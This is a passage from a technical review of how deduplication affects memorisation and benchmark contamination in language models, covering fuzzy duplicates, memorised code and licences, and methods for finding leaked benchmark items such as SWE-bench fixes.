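| C4 after MinHash | 0.189% | 0.264% |
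| C4 after substring removal | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass over the training data, MinHash had reduced copying tenfold and substring removal had reduced it fourteenfold. After two passes, the reductions were sixfold and ninefold, because the models trained on deduplicated text copied more than after one pass and the model trained on the original text copied less.

Prompting increased copying. When Lee and colleagues gave the original model the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, its output closely matched the real continuation over 40% of the time. The other two models copied less, but they still copied more from documents with duplicates in the original corpus than from unique ones.

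Carlini and colleagues then ran their extraction test on the same three models and sorted the passages by how often each had occurred in the original C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained after substring removal completed 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original C4, a statistically significant difference. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than less repeated ones.

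This is surprising, because substring removal should leave about one copy of any long passage, whether it started with 10 copies or 1,000. Carlini and colleagues suggest that deduplication at this scale always misses some copies, partly because "duplicate" has several valid definitions. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no test of it with the result. It could be tested directly by searching the deduplicated corpus for altered copies of the passages that the models still complete.

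Another possible explanation is that the most repeated passages are easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 models, which fill in missing words, completed passages with 138–158 copies more often than passages with 159–196 copies because the first group consisted mostly of white space. Running the C4 passages through a model not trained on C4 would show how much of the remaining extraction is due to predictability.

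The results without prompts look better than those with prompts because a model may rarely start a memorised passage on its own but still complete it when given the first half. A low rate of unprompted copying therefore offers little reassurance if an attacker already has part of a document.

### Copies with small changes

Altered copies could explain why heavily repeated passages stay extractable. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to memorisation. They call an altered copy a fuzzy duplicate. The main experiment worked as follows:

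1. They generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens each.
2. They set aside a random half and inserted the other half into 100 public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes.
3. They trained existing models on the books for one pass. The models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters.
4. They used each model's loss on the original passages to guess which ones it had seen. If the model has memorised a passage, its loss on it tends to be lower.
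5. They repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies, and found how many exact copies made the guesses equally accurate.

The result is a weight, ρ, for each altered copy. If nine altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each has a weight of about 6/9 = 0.67. A weight of 1 means that the altered copy contributes as much as an exact one, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. These are the weights for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters:

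| Change to each copy | Weight ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| 50% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

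The other three models gave similar results for replaced tokens. Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. A copy with 15% random tokens makes little sense, yet it contributed more to memorisation than any of the paraphrases. Word-based methods such as MinHash therefore measure the right kind of similarity, but their usual thresholds are too high to find these copies.

If 10% of a file's tokens change at random, about 59% (0.9⁵) of its five-token shingles remain unchanged, which gives a similarity of 0.42 by the earlier formula. That is well below every common threshold, so MinHash would keep both files. Substring removal would also miss most such copies, because a 100-token passage with ten random replacements has less than a 1% chance of keeping a run of 50 tokens intact. Yet each of these copies contributes more than half as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

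#### Fuzzy duplicates in deduplicated corpora

Shilov and colleagues also searched for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had removed documents with a similarity above 0.8, using 13-token shingles. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that still had about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions of them, and scaled up the counts.

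Besides its 1,000 exact copies, the average passage had about 4,000 copies within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Each copy within 14 edits counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, so together they count as at least 2,400, more than twice the actual number of exact copies. Many of the near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts.

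Removing repeated 50-token strings would help, especially with the closest copies, because real edits are often clustered and leave long runs intact. But about 2,500 copies within 20 edits would remain for each passage. Shilov and colleagues give copies this close a weight of 0.3 or more, so together they would still be equivalent to at least 750 exact copies. This estimate assumes that the weights still add up across thousands of copies, which an experiment with ten copies per passage cannot show.

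These counts support the hypothesis that deduplication of C4 missed many copies of the most repeated passages, but only indirectly, because SlimPajama is a different corpus. The passages are also unusual, since Shilov and colleagues chose them for their many exact copies and did not expect randomly chosen passages to have many altered copies. Still, SlimPajama contains over 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 copies.

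*Mosaic Memory*, an earlier paper by the same team (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), reports similar copies in The Pile. Almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one other copy with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% had as many altered copies as exact ones. Carlini and colleagues counted only exact copies in The Pile, so their curve probably understates how often the models were trained on some passages.

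### Completing text that is not in the training data

Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes a more direct test of whether removing a passage stops a model from producing it. Liu's team trained a model, identified texts that it could complete word for word, removed them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the removed texts. A much stricter filter, which removed every sequence that shared any run of five tokens with one of these texts, reduced the share to about 1%.

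Most of the remaining completions therefore depended on other text that shared some wording with the removed passages. Some of it consisted of near-copies that the exact filter had missed. The rest may have taught the model a general pattern. For example, a model that has seen other numbered lists can continue "Part I, Part II, Part III" without having seen that exact list. Liu gives both explanations, but the 40% figure does not show how much each contributes.

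The stricter filter is impractical for deduplication. In JavaScript, the start of an ordinary loop, `for (let i = 0`, has more than five tokens, so a filter for one memorised function could delete every file that contains such a loop.

Liu's team also showed the reverse, using altered versions of a passage that a model had never seen, for example with the case of letters randomly switched or many of the tokens replaced. These versions shared no runs of tokens with the original, but after a little training on them, the model could complete the original word for word.

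Both results limit what a search of the training data can prove. If a person asks a developer to delete a document, removing that exact document may not stop the model from reproducing it. A word-for-word completion is strong evidence that the training data contained the passage or something close to it, but it does not prove that the data contained the exact passage.

### How many copies it takes

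Naturally repeated text tends to be simpler, which makes it hard to tell whether a model memorised a passage because it was repeated or because it was simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomising how often each passage appeared. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into a deduplicated web corpus. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The inserted text made up at most 0.08% of the data, too little to reduce the models' general performance.

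In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the model to supply missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy when an attacker knew the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the person's name. For Wikipedia passages, memorisation was detectable from the model's loss at four copies, but the model reproduced them word for word only at 16. An audit that counts only exact reproduction can therefore miss early signs of memorisation.

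The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the same passages less well when the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that the risk depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the corpus. The 16 copies that exposed a biography might therefore be harmless in a corpus of several trillion tokens, although larger models memorise passages from fewer copies.

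Dilution protects text whose number of copies stays fixed as the corpus grows, such as one person's biography. It should protect licence notices and widely copied functions less, because their copies roughly double when the number of source files doubles.

The timing of the copies also affects memorisation. Wei and colleagues trained further models in which the inserted passages appeared only during one part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had forgotten them, but when they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout. A developer who suspects that one source contains sensitive text can therefore train on that source early. This only works if later data doesn't contain the same text, which is another reason to look for altered copies across sources.

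Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply personal details. At high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies when the prompt contained only a name. This is consistent with the low weights that Shilov and colleagues found for paraphrases, because their experiment measured memory for exact wording, whereas the biographies tested memory for facts. Deduplication by wording does little to stop a model from memorising a fact that many documents state in different words.

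### What code models reproduce

Code seems to be easier to memorise than ordinary web text. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained existing models for one more pass on a million short sequences from each of several sources. They gave each model 50 tokens of a sequence and compared its output with the next 50, leaving out sequences that the model could complete before this training. A model with 1.4 billion parameters memorised 2.56% of the sequences from The Stack but only 0.015% of those from FineWeb. They did not deduplicate the training data for these runs, so part of the difference may come from copied files.

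They then compared memorised code with code that was equally easy for the model to learn but had not been memorised. For each 50-token continuation, they added up how often each of its eight-token runs occurred elsewhere in the training data. The typical total was higher for memorised code in all four groups, with the gap ranging from 6,000 against 3,100 to 13,000 against 298. This links memorisation to short repeated passages, which file-level deduplication does not remove.

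#### Licences and boilerplate

Licence notices are the clearest example of a repeated block that models reproduce. Carlini and colleagues found that the passages all their models had memorised were mostly unconventional texts, such as code snippets, or highly repeated ones, such as open-source licences.

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) tested memorisation in code that had already gone through exact and near-deduplication. They trained six code models for six passes on Python files from 25 popular repositories, then tested 3,000 snippets from those files. Licences were by far the most frequently memorised type of snippet, but their exact memorisation rate is uncertain because they made up only 0.7% of the sample, or about 21 snippets.

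Among snippets of actual code, import statements had the highest memorisation rate. Catal and colleagues also say that control flow, such as loops and conditions, was the second most memorised type, at 25.2%. But 25.2% is also the share of control flow among the code snippets they tested, so it probably isn't a memorisation rate.

Frequent snippets were more likely to be memorised, with an odds ratio of 3.17 for the broad snippet types and 8.91 for the types of code. These ratios do not show how many copies it takes for a snippet to be memorised. *Hubble* gives such numbers for English text, but the studies of code do not provide an equivalent curve. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), for example, tested pre-training code with more than three copies but could not control the number of copies.

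#### Functions and whole projects

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for functions that an owner might want to protect, such as those containing business rules. They gave each model the start of a function and up to 250 tokens of context, and checked whether it produced nearly the same code as the original. They gave the same prompt to a reference model, usually a version from before the relevant stage of training. A function counted as memorised only if the model being tested reproduced it and the reference model did not.

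By this measure, the models had memorised between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. The comparison with earlier versions made a large difference. On one set of Python functions, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reproduced 1.6%, but its earlier version already reproduced 1.2%.

The Python functions that the model reproduced almost exactly had an average of 4.76 near-copies in the training data, while those it did not reproduce in any form had an average of 0.22. Meeus and colleagues counted functions as near-copies at a Jaccard similarity of 0.4 or more, so even a function-level search with a threshold of 0.7 would miss some of these pairs. The result is a correlation, and simple functions may be both easier to copy and easier to predict.

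The models also reproduced the behaviour of some functions in differently written code. Meeus and colleagues detected this by running the original and generated functions on the same inputs. They found that 0.3% to 3.4% of functions behaved the same as the original but shared little text with it, again excluding those that the reference model could produce. In one case, a model rebuilt a function's fixed values for particular cities. Python functions of this kind averaged 83 near-copies in meaning but fewer than one in wording, so text-based deduplication would leave most of those copies in place.

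Current commercial models can also reproduce large parts of whole projects. *E2E-SWE* (2026) describes 186 tasks in which a model builds a program from a specification based on a public GitHub repository. It measures the share of 12-token runs in the model's code that also occur in the original. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, this share exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each, and 75% on 8 to 13. For eight other models, it never exceeded 50%. Standard code accounts for some of the overlap, but it would raise the share for every model, so it cannot easily explain the gap. The comparison does not show how often each repository appeared in the training data.

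### Separating harmless from harmful copying

Most counts of copied text do not distinguish a licence notice from a password. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not, and say that much of the copied text they saw was relatively harmless. A developer who wants to know the risk has to sort the copied passages by type.

| Copied text | Possible harm | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text that follows from the prompt, such as a run of dates | None | Exclude it by testing a model that has not seen the source |
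| Imports and common boilerplate | Very little | Mask or ignore it |
| Licence notices | A notice attached to the wrong code | Strip the notice and record the licence separately |
| A distinctive function | Use that breaks the owner's licence | Compare functions and check the licence of the source |
| A password, an API key or personal data | Loss of security or privacy, even from one copy | Search for it directly and delete every copy |

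*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of the first type, such as repeated filler text and consecutive dates, which a model can continue perfectly from the prompt alone.

Similar text is not enough to identify harmful copying of code. Meeus and colleagues found that 67% of the functions they flagged for similar text did not behave like the original. Many shared only boilerplate, comments or part of the code with it. Running both functions on the same inputs can separate these cases from copied logic, but it took two to five minutes per function.

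Licence notices are mostly harmless, and Lee and colleagues warn that deleting repeated attributions can leave a model that reproduces content without naming its source. In code, a model that has learned a function without its notice could reproduce the function and leave the user unaware of its licence terms.

Credentials are the most serious case, and the evidence on them is thin. Catal and colleagues cite earlier work in which code models reproduced email addresses and API keys, but these studies do not report how many copies of a key must be in the training data before a model reproduces it. File-level deduplication is poor protection because it would remove identical copies of a configuration file but leave a key in a setup block that programmers have pasted into many different files. Even deduplication that found every repeat would normally keep one copy. Lee and colleagues make the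 same point about bank passwords and medical records, which they say developers should never include in training data.

#### Other protections

Developers can also look for passages that a model is likely to memorise. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which sequences these would be, using the original model's loss and other signals. Removing the 10% of code sequences with the highest predicted risk reduced memorisation from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% reduced it only to 3.65%. For every source they tested, removing the 10% with the highest predicted risk raised perplexity on new text by at most 1.6%. But such a classifier may miss a rare password, so developers still have to search for credentials.

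Differential privacy changes training by limiting how much any one example can affect the model and adding random noise to each update. Catal and colleagues found that even a mild setting cut the memorisation of licences by about 70% and almost eliminated that of import statements, without significantly lowering the models' scores on programming tasks. Licences were still the most memorised type. As Carlini and colleagues point out, differential privacy does not work well for text with many copies, because it limits the effect of each copy but those effects still add up. Developers who use it therefore still need to remove repeated passages first.

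## Residual repetition and contaminated evaluations

Repeated text can also inflate a model's test scores, because a score partly measures memory when the test uses text the model saw in training. If the test files are held out from the model's own corpus, copies of them may remain in the training part. If the test is a public benchmark, its questions and answers may have entered the corpus from many places. Deduplication solves most of the problem with held-out files, but finding benchmark text requires a separate search.

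### Held-out files with copies in the training data

Suppose a developer trains on a random 60% of the files and holds out the rest. If a held-out file has one copy elsewhere in the collection, that copy is in the training part 60% of the time. If it has four copies, at least one is in the training part 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴).

Allamanis estimated, for ten code datasets, the share of held-out files that would have a near-copy in the training set. The share ranged from 5.7% in a small Java dataset to 77.8% in Concode, a dataset of single Java functions. Keeping each project entirely on one side of the split reduced the share from 24.1% to 8.9% in a large Java dataset. Some near-copies remain because projects also contain copies of each other's files.

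Allamanis measured how near-copies of training files affect scores by testing the same trained models on held-out files with and without them. The table shows the models' accuracy on JavaScript code.

| What the model predicts | Copies in the test | No copies in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Next token, identifiers only | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Variable names removed from a file | 55.0% | 34.4% |
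| Next string literal | 43.9% | 25.6% |

Copies doubled the score on identifiers, the names that programmers choose. A model can often infer a bracket or an operator from the grammar, but an unusual name is hard to guess unless the model has seen the file. The gap between scores with and without copies widened when Allamanis made the next-token model larger, so copies can change which of two models looks better.

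Some tests should include copies. A tool that restores variable names in compressed web code will process the same libraries repeatedly, so a test without them would understate the tool's usefulness.

Held-out web text has the same problem. Lee and colleagues found near-copies in the training data for 4.6% of the validation pages in C4 and 14.4% of those in RealNews. One 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times in C4's training part and 61 times in its validation part. They also measured the perplexity of models that other teams had trained:

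| Model and test data | Full validation set | Texts with a near-copy in training | Texts without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base, RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL, RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL's perplexity on the full set is about 8% lower than on texts without a copy, and GROVER-XL's is about 3% lower. Some of the difference may arise because copied text often follows a template, which makes it easier to predict even for a model that was not trained on it.

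The remedy is to deduplicate the training and held-out parts together and always keep the held-out copy, as Lee and colleagues did. This still leaves shared passages. In the original C4, 1.38% of validation tokens were in a 50-token passage that also occurred in the training part. Suppose a held-out code file has 1,000 tokens, including a 170-token licence notice that the model has memorized. If the loss is 1.0 on the other tokens and close to 0 on the notice, the average is about 0.83. To measure how well the model predicts new code, a developer should leave such passages out of the average.

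### Why deduplication does not remove benchmarks

HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short Python functions. SWE-bench tests whether it can fix real bugs reported in 12 Python projects. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, lists three ways in which benchmark items enter a corpus: web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from them, and public datasets that include test questions.

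The answers to a bug-fixing benchmark are also in the source projects, because the maintainers have merged the fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six such benchmarks. Over 85% of the source repositories were in The Stack v2, and more than half of the fixes were still present in the repositories.

Deduplication reduces the number of copies of a benchmark item but leaves one. If 1,000 identical pages list the HumanEval solutions, one page stays. A single copy can still affect a score. When Wei and colleagues added test questions to a clean corpus of 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks they inserted.

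File similarity also reveals little about a short item in a long file. Suppose that a 2,000-token file contains a 100-token benchmark solution, and that all its five-token shingles are distinct. The solution has 96 shingles and the file has 1,996, so

J = 96 / 1,996 = 0.05

C(solution in file) = 96 / 96 = 1

Even if a developer added the solution to the corpus as a separate file, MinHash with 17 bands of 15 hashes would have about a 3 in 10¹⁹ chance of matching the two. MinHash can find copies of an entire benchmark file, but finding single items requires a containment test or a search for shared runs of tokens.

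### Benchmark fixes in a project's history

A corpus that includes past versions of files can contain the same fix many times. Chopra counted these copies for the 2,229 SWE-bench tasks whose official fix could be applied cleanly. A version counted as a copy if it contained, word for word, at least 90% of the lines the fix added, excluding lines with fewer than 12 non-space characters.

The median fix appeared in 18 later versions of the files it changed on the project's main branch, and in 24 across all branches. Within a year of the fix, the median was eight. Medians for single projects ranged from 10 for Django and Astropy to 44 for Matplotlib. Removing the fixed file by its hash removes only that one version, because the later versions also contain other edits.

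The count is less reliable for the 23% of fixes that added at most two substantial lines, because in 9.1% of these fixes the lines already occurred before the fix, compared with 2.8% for longer fixes. But Chopra did not search forks or copies in other projects, so a large corpus probably contains more copies than the count includes.

### Filtering before or after deduplication

The order of the two steps determines what remains of a file that contains a fix. The table uses the earlier example of `utils.py`, with 30 versions, under three assumptions: version 22 introduced the fix and all later versions contain it, all 30 versions form one group, and the developer keeps the newest version.

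| Steps | What stays in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Deduplicate only | Version 30, with the fix |
| Remove version 22 by its hash, then deduplicate | Version 30, with the fix |
| Remove every version with the fix, then deduplicate | Version 21, without the fix |
| Deduplicate, then remove every version with the fix | Nothing |

Filtering before deduplication keeps the file in roughly the state from which the benchmark starts, but that version is out of date, and the filter has to search the whole history. After deduplication, the filter has far less text to search, but it may remove the file entirely. Chopra derived these outcomes from how deduplication works and did not run the filter in either position.

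A developer who has recorded the groups could avoid most of the extra searching. The program would check only the newest version in each group and, if that version contains a fix, move back one version at a time until it finds a clean one.

Versions of a file do not always form one group. By Chopra's approximate measure, 77% of the versions with a fix were similar enough to the fixed file to join its group. The rest would form other groups, and each group could leave another copy behind.

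Some developers of training data for coding agents avoid the search by excluding the 12 SWE-bench repositories or all code newer than a certain date. Excluding repositories by name misses forks and projects that copied the files. A cutoff date before the fix was written avoids this problem but also excludes all newer code.

### How to search for benchmark items

Decontamination has seven steps:

1. Collect the questions, reference answers and hidden tests of every benchmark that the model may face. For a bug-fixing benchmark, include the lines that each fix adds.
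2. Normalise the benchmark and the corpus in the same way. Standardising white space and letter case is usually safe, but code should keep its operators and brackets.
3. Cut the items into overlapping runs of n tokens and store them in an index. The index holds only the benchmarks, so it stays small while the program reads through the corpus once.
4. Choose n, and decide whether one shared run is enough or whether a larger part of the item has to match.
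5. Read a sample of the matches and exclude runs that are common in unrelated files.
6. Apply the search to every version, branch and data source, including synthetic and fine-tuning data, and remove the matching documents.
7. Plant some altered benchmark items in the data and check how many the search finds.

The run length is harder to choose for code than for prose. The JavaScript loop header in the audit example has 17 tokens, so a limit of 13 code tokens would flag every file that contains the same header. A limit of 35 tokens, based on Gabel and Su's measurements, would avoid most of these accidental matches, but many benchmark solutions are shorter than that. For short solutions, a developer can require a match on the whole solution and on either the function's name or part of the question.

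Training data can contain text from a benchmark without revealing the answers. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, searched samples of four web corpora for runs of 13 words from 12 English benchmarks. The highest match rate was 11.25%, for a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. These matches were in the passages, which the model receives during the test anyway, and did not include the answers.

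### Published rules and the copies they miss

According to Lee and colleagues, GPT-3's developers removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with an evaluation example. Chopra writes that StarCoder's developers removed files that contained a benchmark's questions or solutions as exact substrings. Newer rules use shorter runs but combine them with other evidence. *IronLLM* (2026), on small models for robots and other devices, describes giving more weight to rare five-token runs and comparing the answers separately. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two open models from Nvidia, describes searching fine-tuning data by wording and by meaning, then using a language model to judge whether each candidate is a copy, a paraphrase or a harmless resemblance.

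| Rule | What has to match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A run of 13 words | Copies with frequent small changes |
| StarCoder | A question or solution as an exact substring | Copies in which both have changed slightly |
| *K2-Horizon* | Runs of eight tokens in the question, with a higher score if more of the item matches | Paraphrases and translations |
| *IronLLM* | Five-token runs, weighted by rarity, or the answer | Paraphrases in the pre-training corpus |
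| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Wording or meaning, confirmed by a judge model | Items that never reach the judge |

Small edits can defeat rules based on shared runs. In a 100-token solution, changing every 13th token takes only seven changes and leaves no run of 13 intact. It takes 12 changes to break every run of eight and 20 to break every run of five. A programmer can easily make that many changes by renaming a variable or two. The three functions below do the same thing:

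```
=== Original ===
def count_vowels(text):
    count = 0
    for letter in text:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            count += 1
    return count

=== Variables renamed ===
def count_vowels(s):
    n = 0
    for c in s:
        if c in "aeiou":
            n += 1
    return n

=== Rewritten ===
def vowels(s):
    return sum(c in "aeiou" for c in s)
```

The renamed version shares no run of more than three tokens with the original, and the rewritten one shares none longer than two, so every rule in the table that relies only on shared wording would miss both. Replacing all variable names with a placeholder before matching would catch the renamed version, but Gabel and Su's measurements suggest it would also produce many more accidental matches.

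*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies of test questions is not enough, because paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can still point to the answer. It is less clear how much such text helps a model. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models could not answer the original questions. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, though, and a more capable one might learn more from paraphrases.

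Decontamination removes little training data, but that data can affect a noticeable share of a test. *K2-Horizon* reports matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its data. The Nemotron search removed about 0.09% of the fine-tuning samples, but these matched 1,808 questions, or 6% of those in the 30 benchmarks.

K2-Horizon searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 it reports results on. Anyone who tests the model on one of the other 190 needs to check for overlap first.

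### How much overlap changes scores

The effect depends on how many test items the model has seen and how many of them it could have solved anyway. If a share q of the items leaked, and the model would otherwise have solved a share a of those, the score rises by at most

q × (1 − a)

If 1% of the items leaked and the model would have solved 60% of them without the leak, the score can rise by only 0.4 percentage points. If 96% leaked, it can rise by at most 38 points. This helps explain why some studies find almost no effect and others a very large one.

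#### Studies that found little effect

Kim and colleagues tested whether contamination explained the success of a method that selects training documents by how closely their vocabulary matches a set of benchmarks. A model with 1.34 billion parameters trained on the selected documents scored 4.13 points higher than one trained on random documents. Only 161 of the 36,934 test items shared a run of 13 words with the corpus, and without those items the advantage was 4.16 points.

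They then removed every training document that shared such a run with any of the 12 benchmarks, repeated the selection and trained new models. The advantage shrank to 3.40 points, mostly because the model trained on random documents gained 0.51 points. The model trained on selected documents lost only 0.22. Removing leaked answers should not improve a model, so at least part of the change is probably random variation between training runs. With so few matches, the experiment could not have found a large effect, and it did not test code.

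*IronLLM* also reports small differences on most benchmarks after decontamination.

#### Models that reproduce the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full with its reference answer and neither had been in the prompt.

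Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, including a spelling mistake in one of the problems. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, and the other two models reproduced 9.1% and 6.7%. Reproducing the text is much stronger evidence of contamination than a high score, because a model is very unlikely to invent the same long question and solution.

The researchers then recalculated each score with all reproduced items marked wrong. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.66%. Across 20 benchmarks, its average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last place among the four models. The least affected model's average fell by 1.3 points.

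The adjusted score of 3.66% exaggerates the effect of the leak. ERNIE had solved all 164 HumanEval problems, and the adjusted score counts only the six it did not reproduce. It could probably have solved many of the others without having seen them. The adjustment is still useful for comparing models.

Strict matching can also miss a leak. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests. The reference solutions in HumanEval+ are probably different, so the HumanEval solutions that ERNIE had memorised did not count as matches.

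#### What a seen question teaches

Wei and colleagues could measure the effect of leaked questions more directly because they inserted a random selection of them. The models became more accurate on the questions they had seen, but they barely improved on unseen questions from the same benchmarks and did worse on some.

The benefit of contamination could depend on the question format. In WinoGrande, a model chooses the word that completes a sentence. When the training data contained WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form, accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank form fell as the number of copies rose. A developer may therefore detect memorisation by testing the model on the same questions in another format.

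#### Evidence from SWE-bench

Several studies suggest that models remember parts of SWE-bench, but the studies measure different kinds of memory. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) tested whether models could name the file that needed fixing without seeing the repository. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), the models succeeded up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on other tasks. The 53% result shows that models can often infer the right file from the bug report or general knowledge of a project, so only the difference between the two rates suggests memory of the benchmark.

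*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test in which experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and checked its answers for details they had not yet revealed. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for quality. In more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled details of the fix or its tests. This second figure is more relevant to scores, because remembering a bug report helps much less than remembering its fix.

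Wu and colleagues estimated the effect on scores by excluding tasks that a model had probably seen. They first tested whether the model knew a project by asking it to complete pieces of the project's code. They chose pieces that recurred within the project but were rare elsewhere and hard to guess, so the method relies on the same repeated blocks that file-level deduplication leaves behind. If a model that had not seen the project had a 10% chance of completing each piece, it would have a 0.16% chance of completing at least five out of ten. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff.

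Without the flagged tasks, the share of medium-difficulty tasks that the ten best submissions solved fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. Flagged tasks may also be easier for reasons unrelated to memorisation, for example if simple fixes tend to stay in the code longer. The method can also miss fixes that maintainers later removed, which matters more for models trained on past versions of the code.

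*SWE Atlas* (2026) provides evidence against simple copying on a different set of tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 completed its refactoring tasks, their code scored 0.08 to 0.16 on two measures of similarity to the reference solutions. But low similarity does not rule out memorisation, because a model could remember how a fix works and write it differently.

#### Hidden tests and newer tasks

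A model can also memorise a benchmark's grading rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that in 9 of 63 command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned requirements found only in the hidden tests, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so in one. In a musical exercise from a related test, the newer model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. Standard vocal ranges also appear in textbooks, so the difference between the two models is better evidence of memorisation than this example.

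According to *SWE Atlas*, OpenAI responded to contamination by no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, while Anthropic left out problems that showed signs of memorisation when it reported results for Opus 4.7. Other benchmarks use tasks from after a model's training data ends. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a lower score on newer tasks does not by itself prove memorisation, because those tasks may also be harder. As Allamanis notes, a programmer may also paste existing code into a new file, so even a test made entirely of recent files needs a search for copies.
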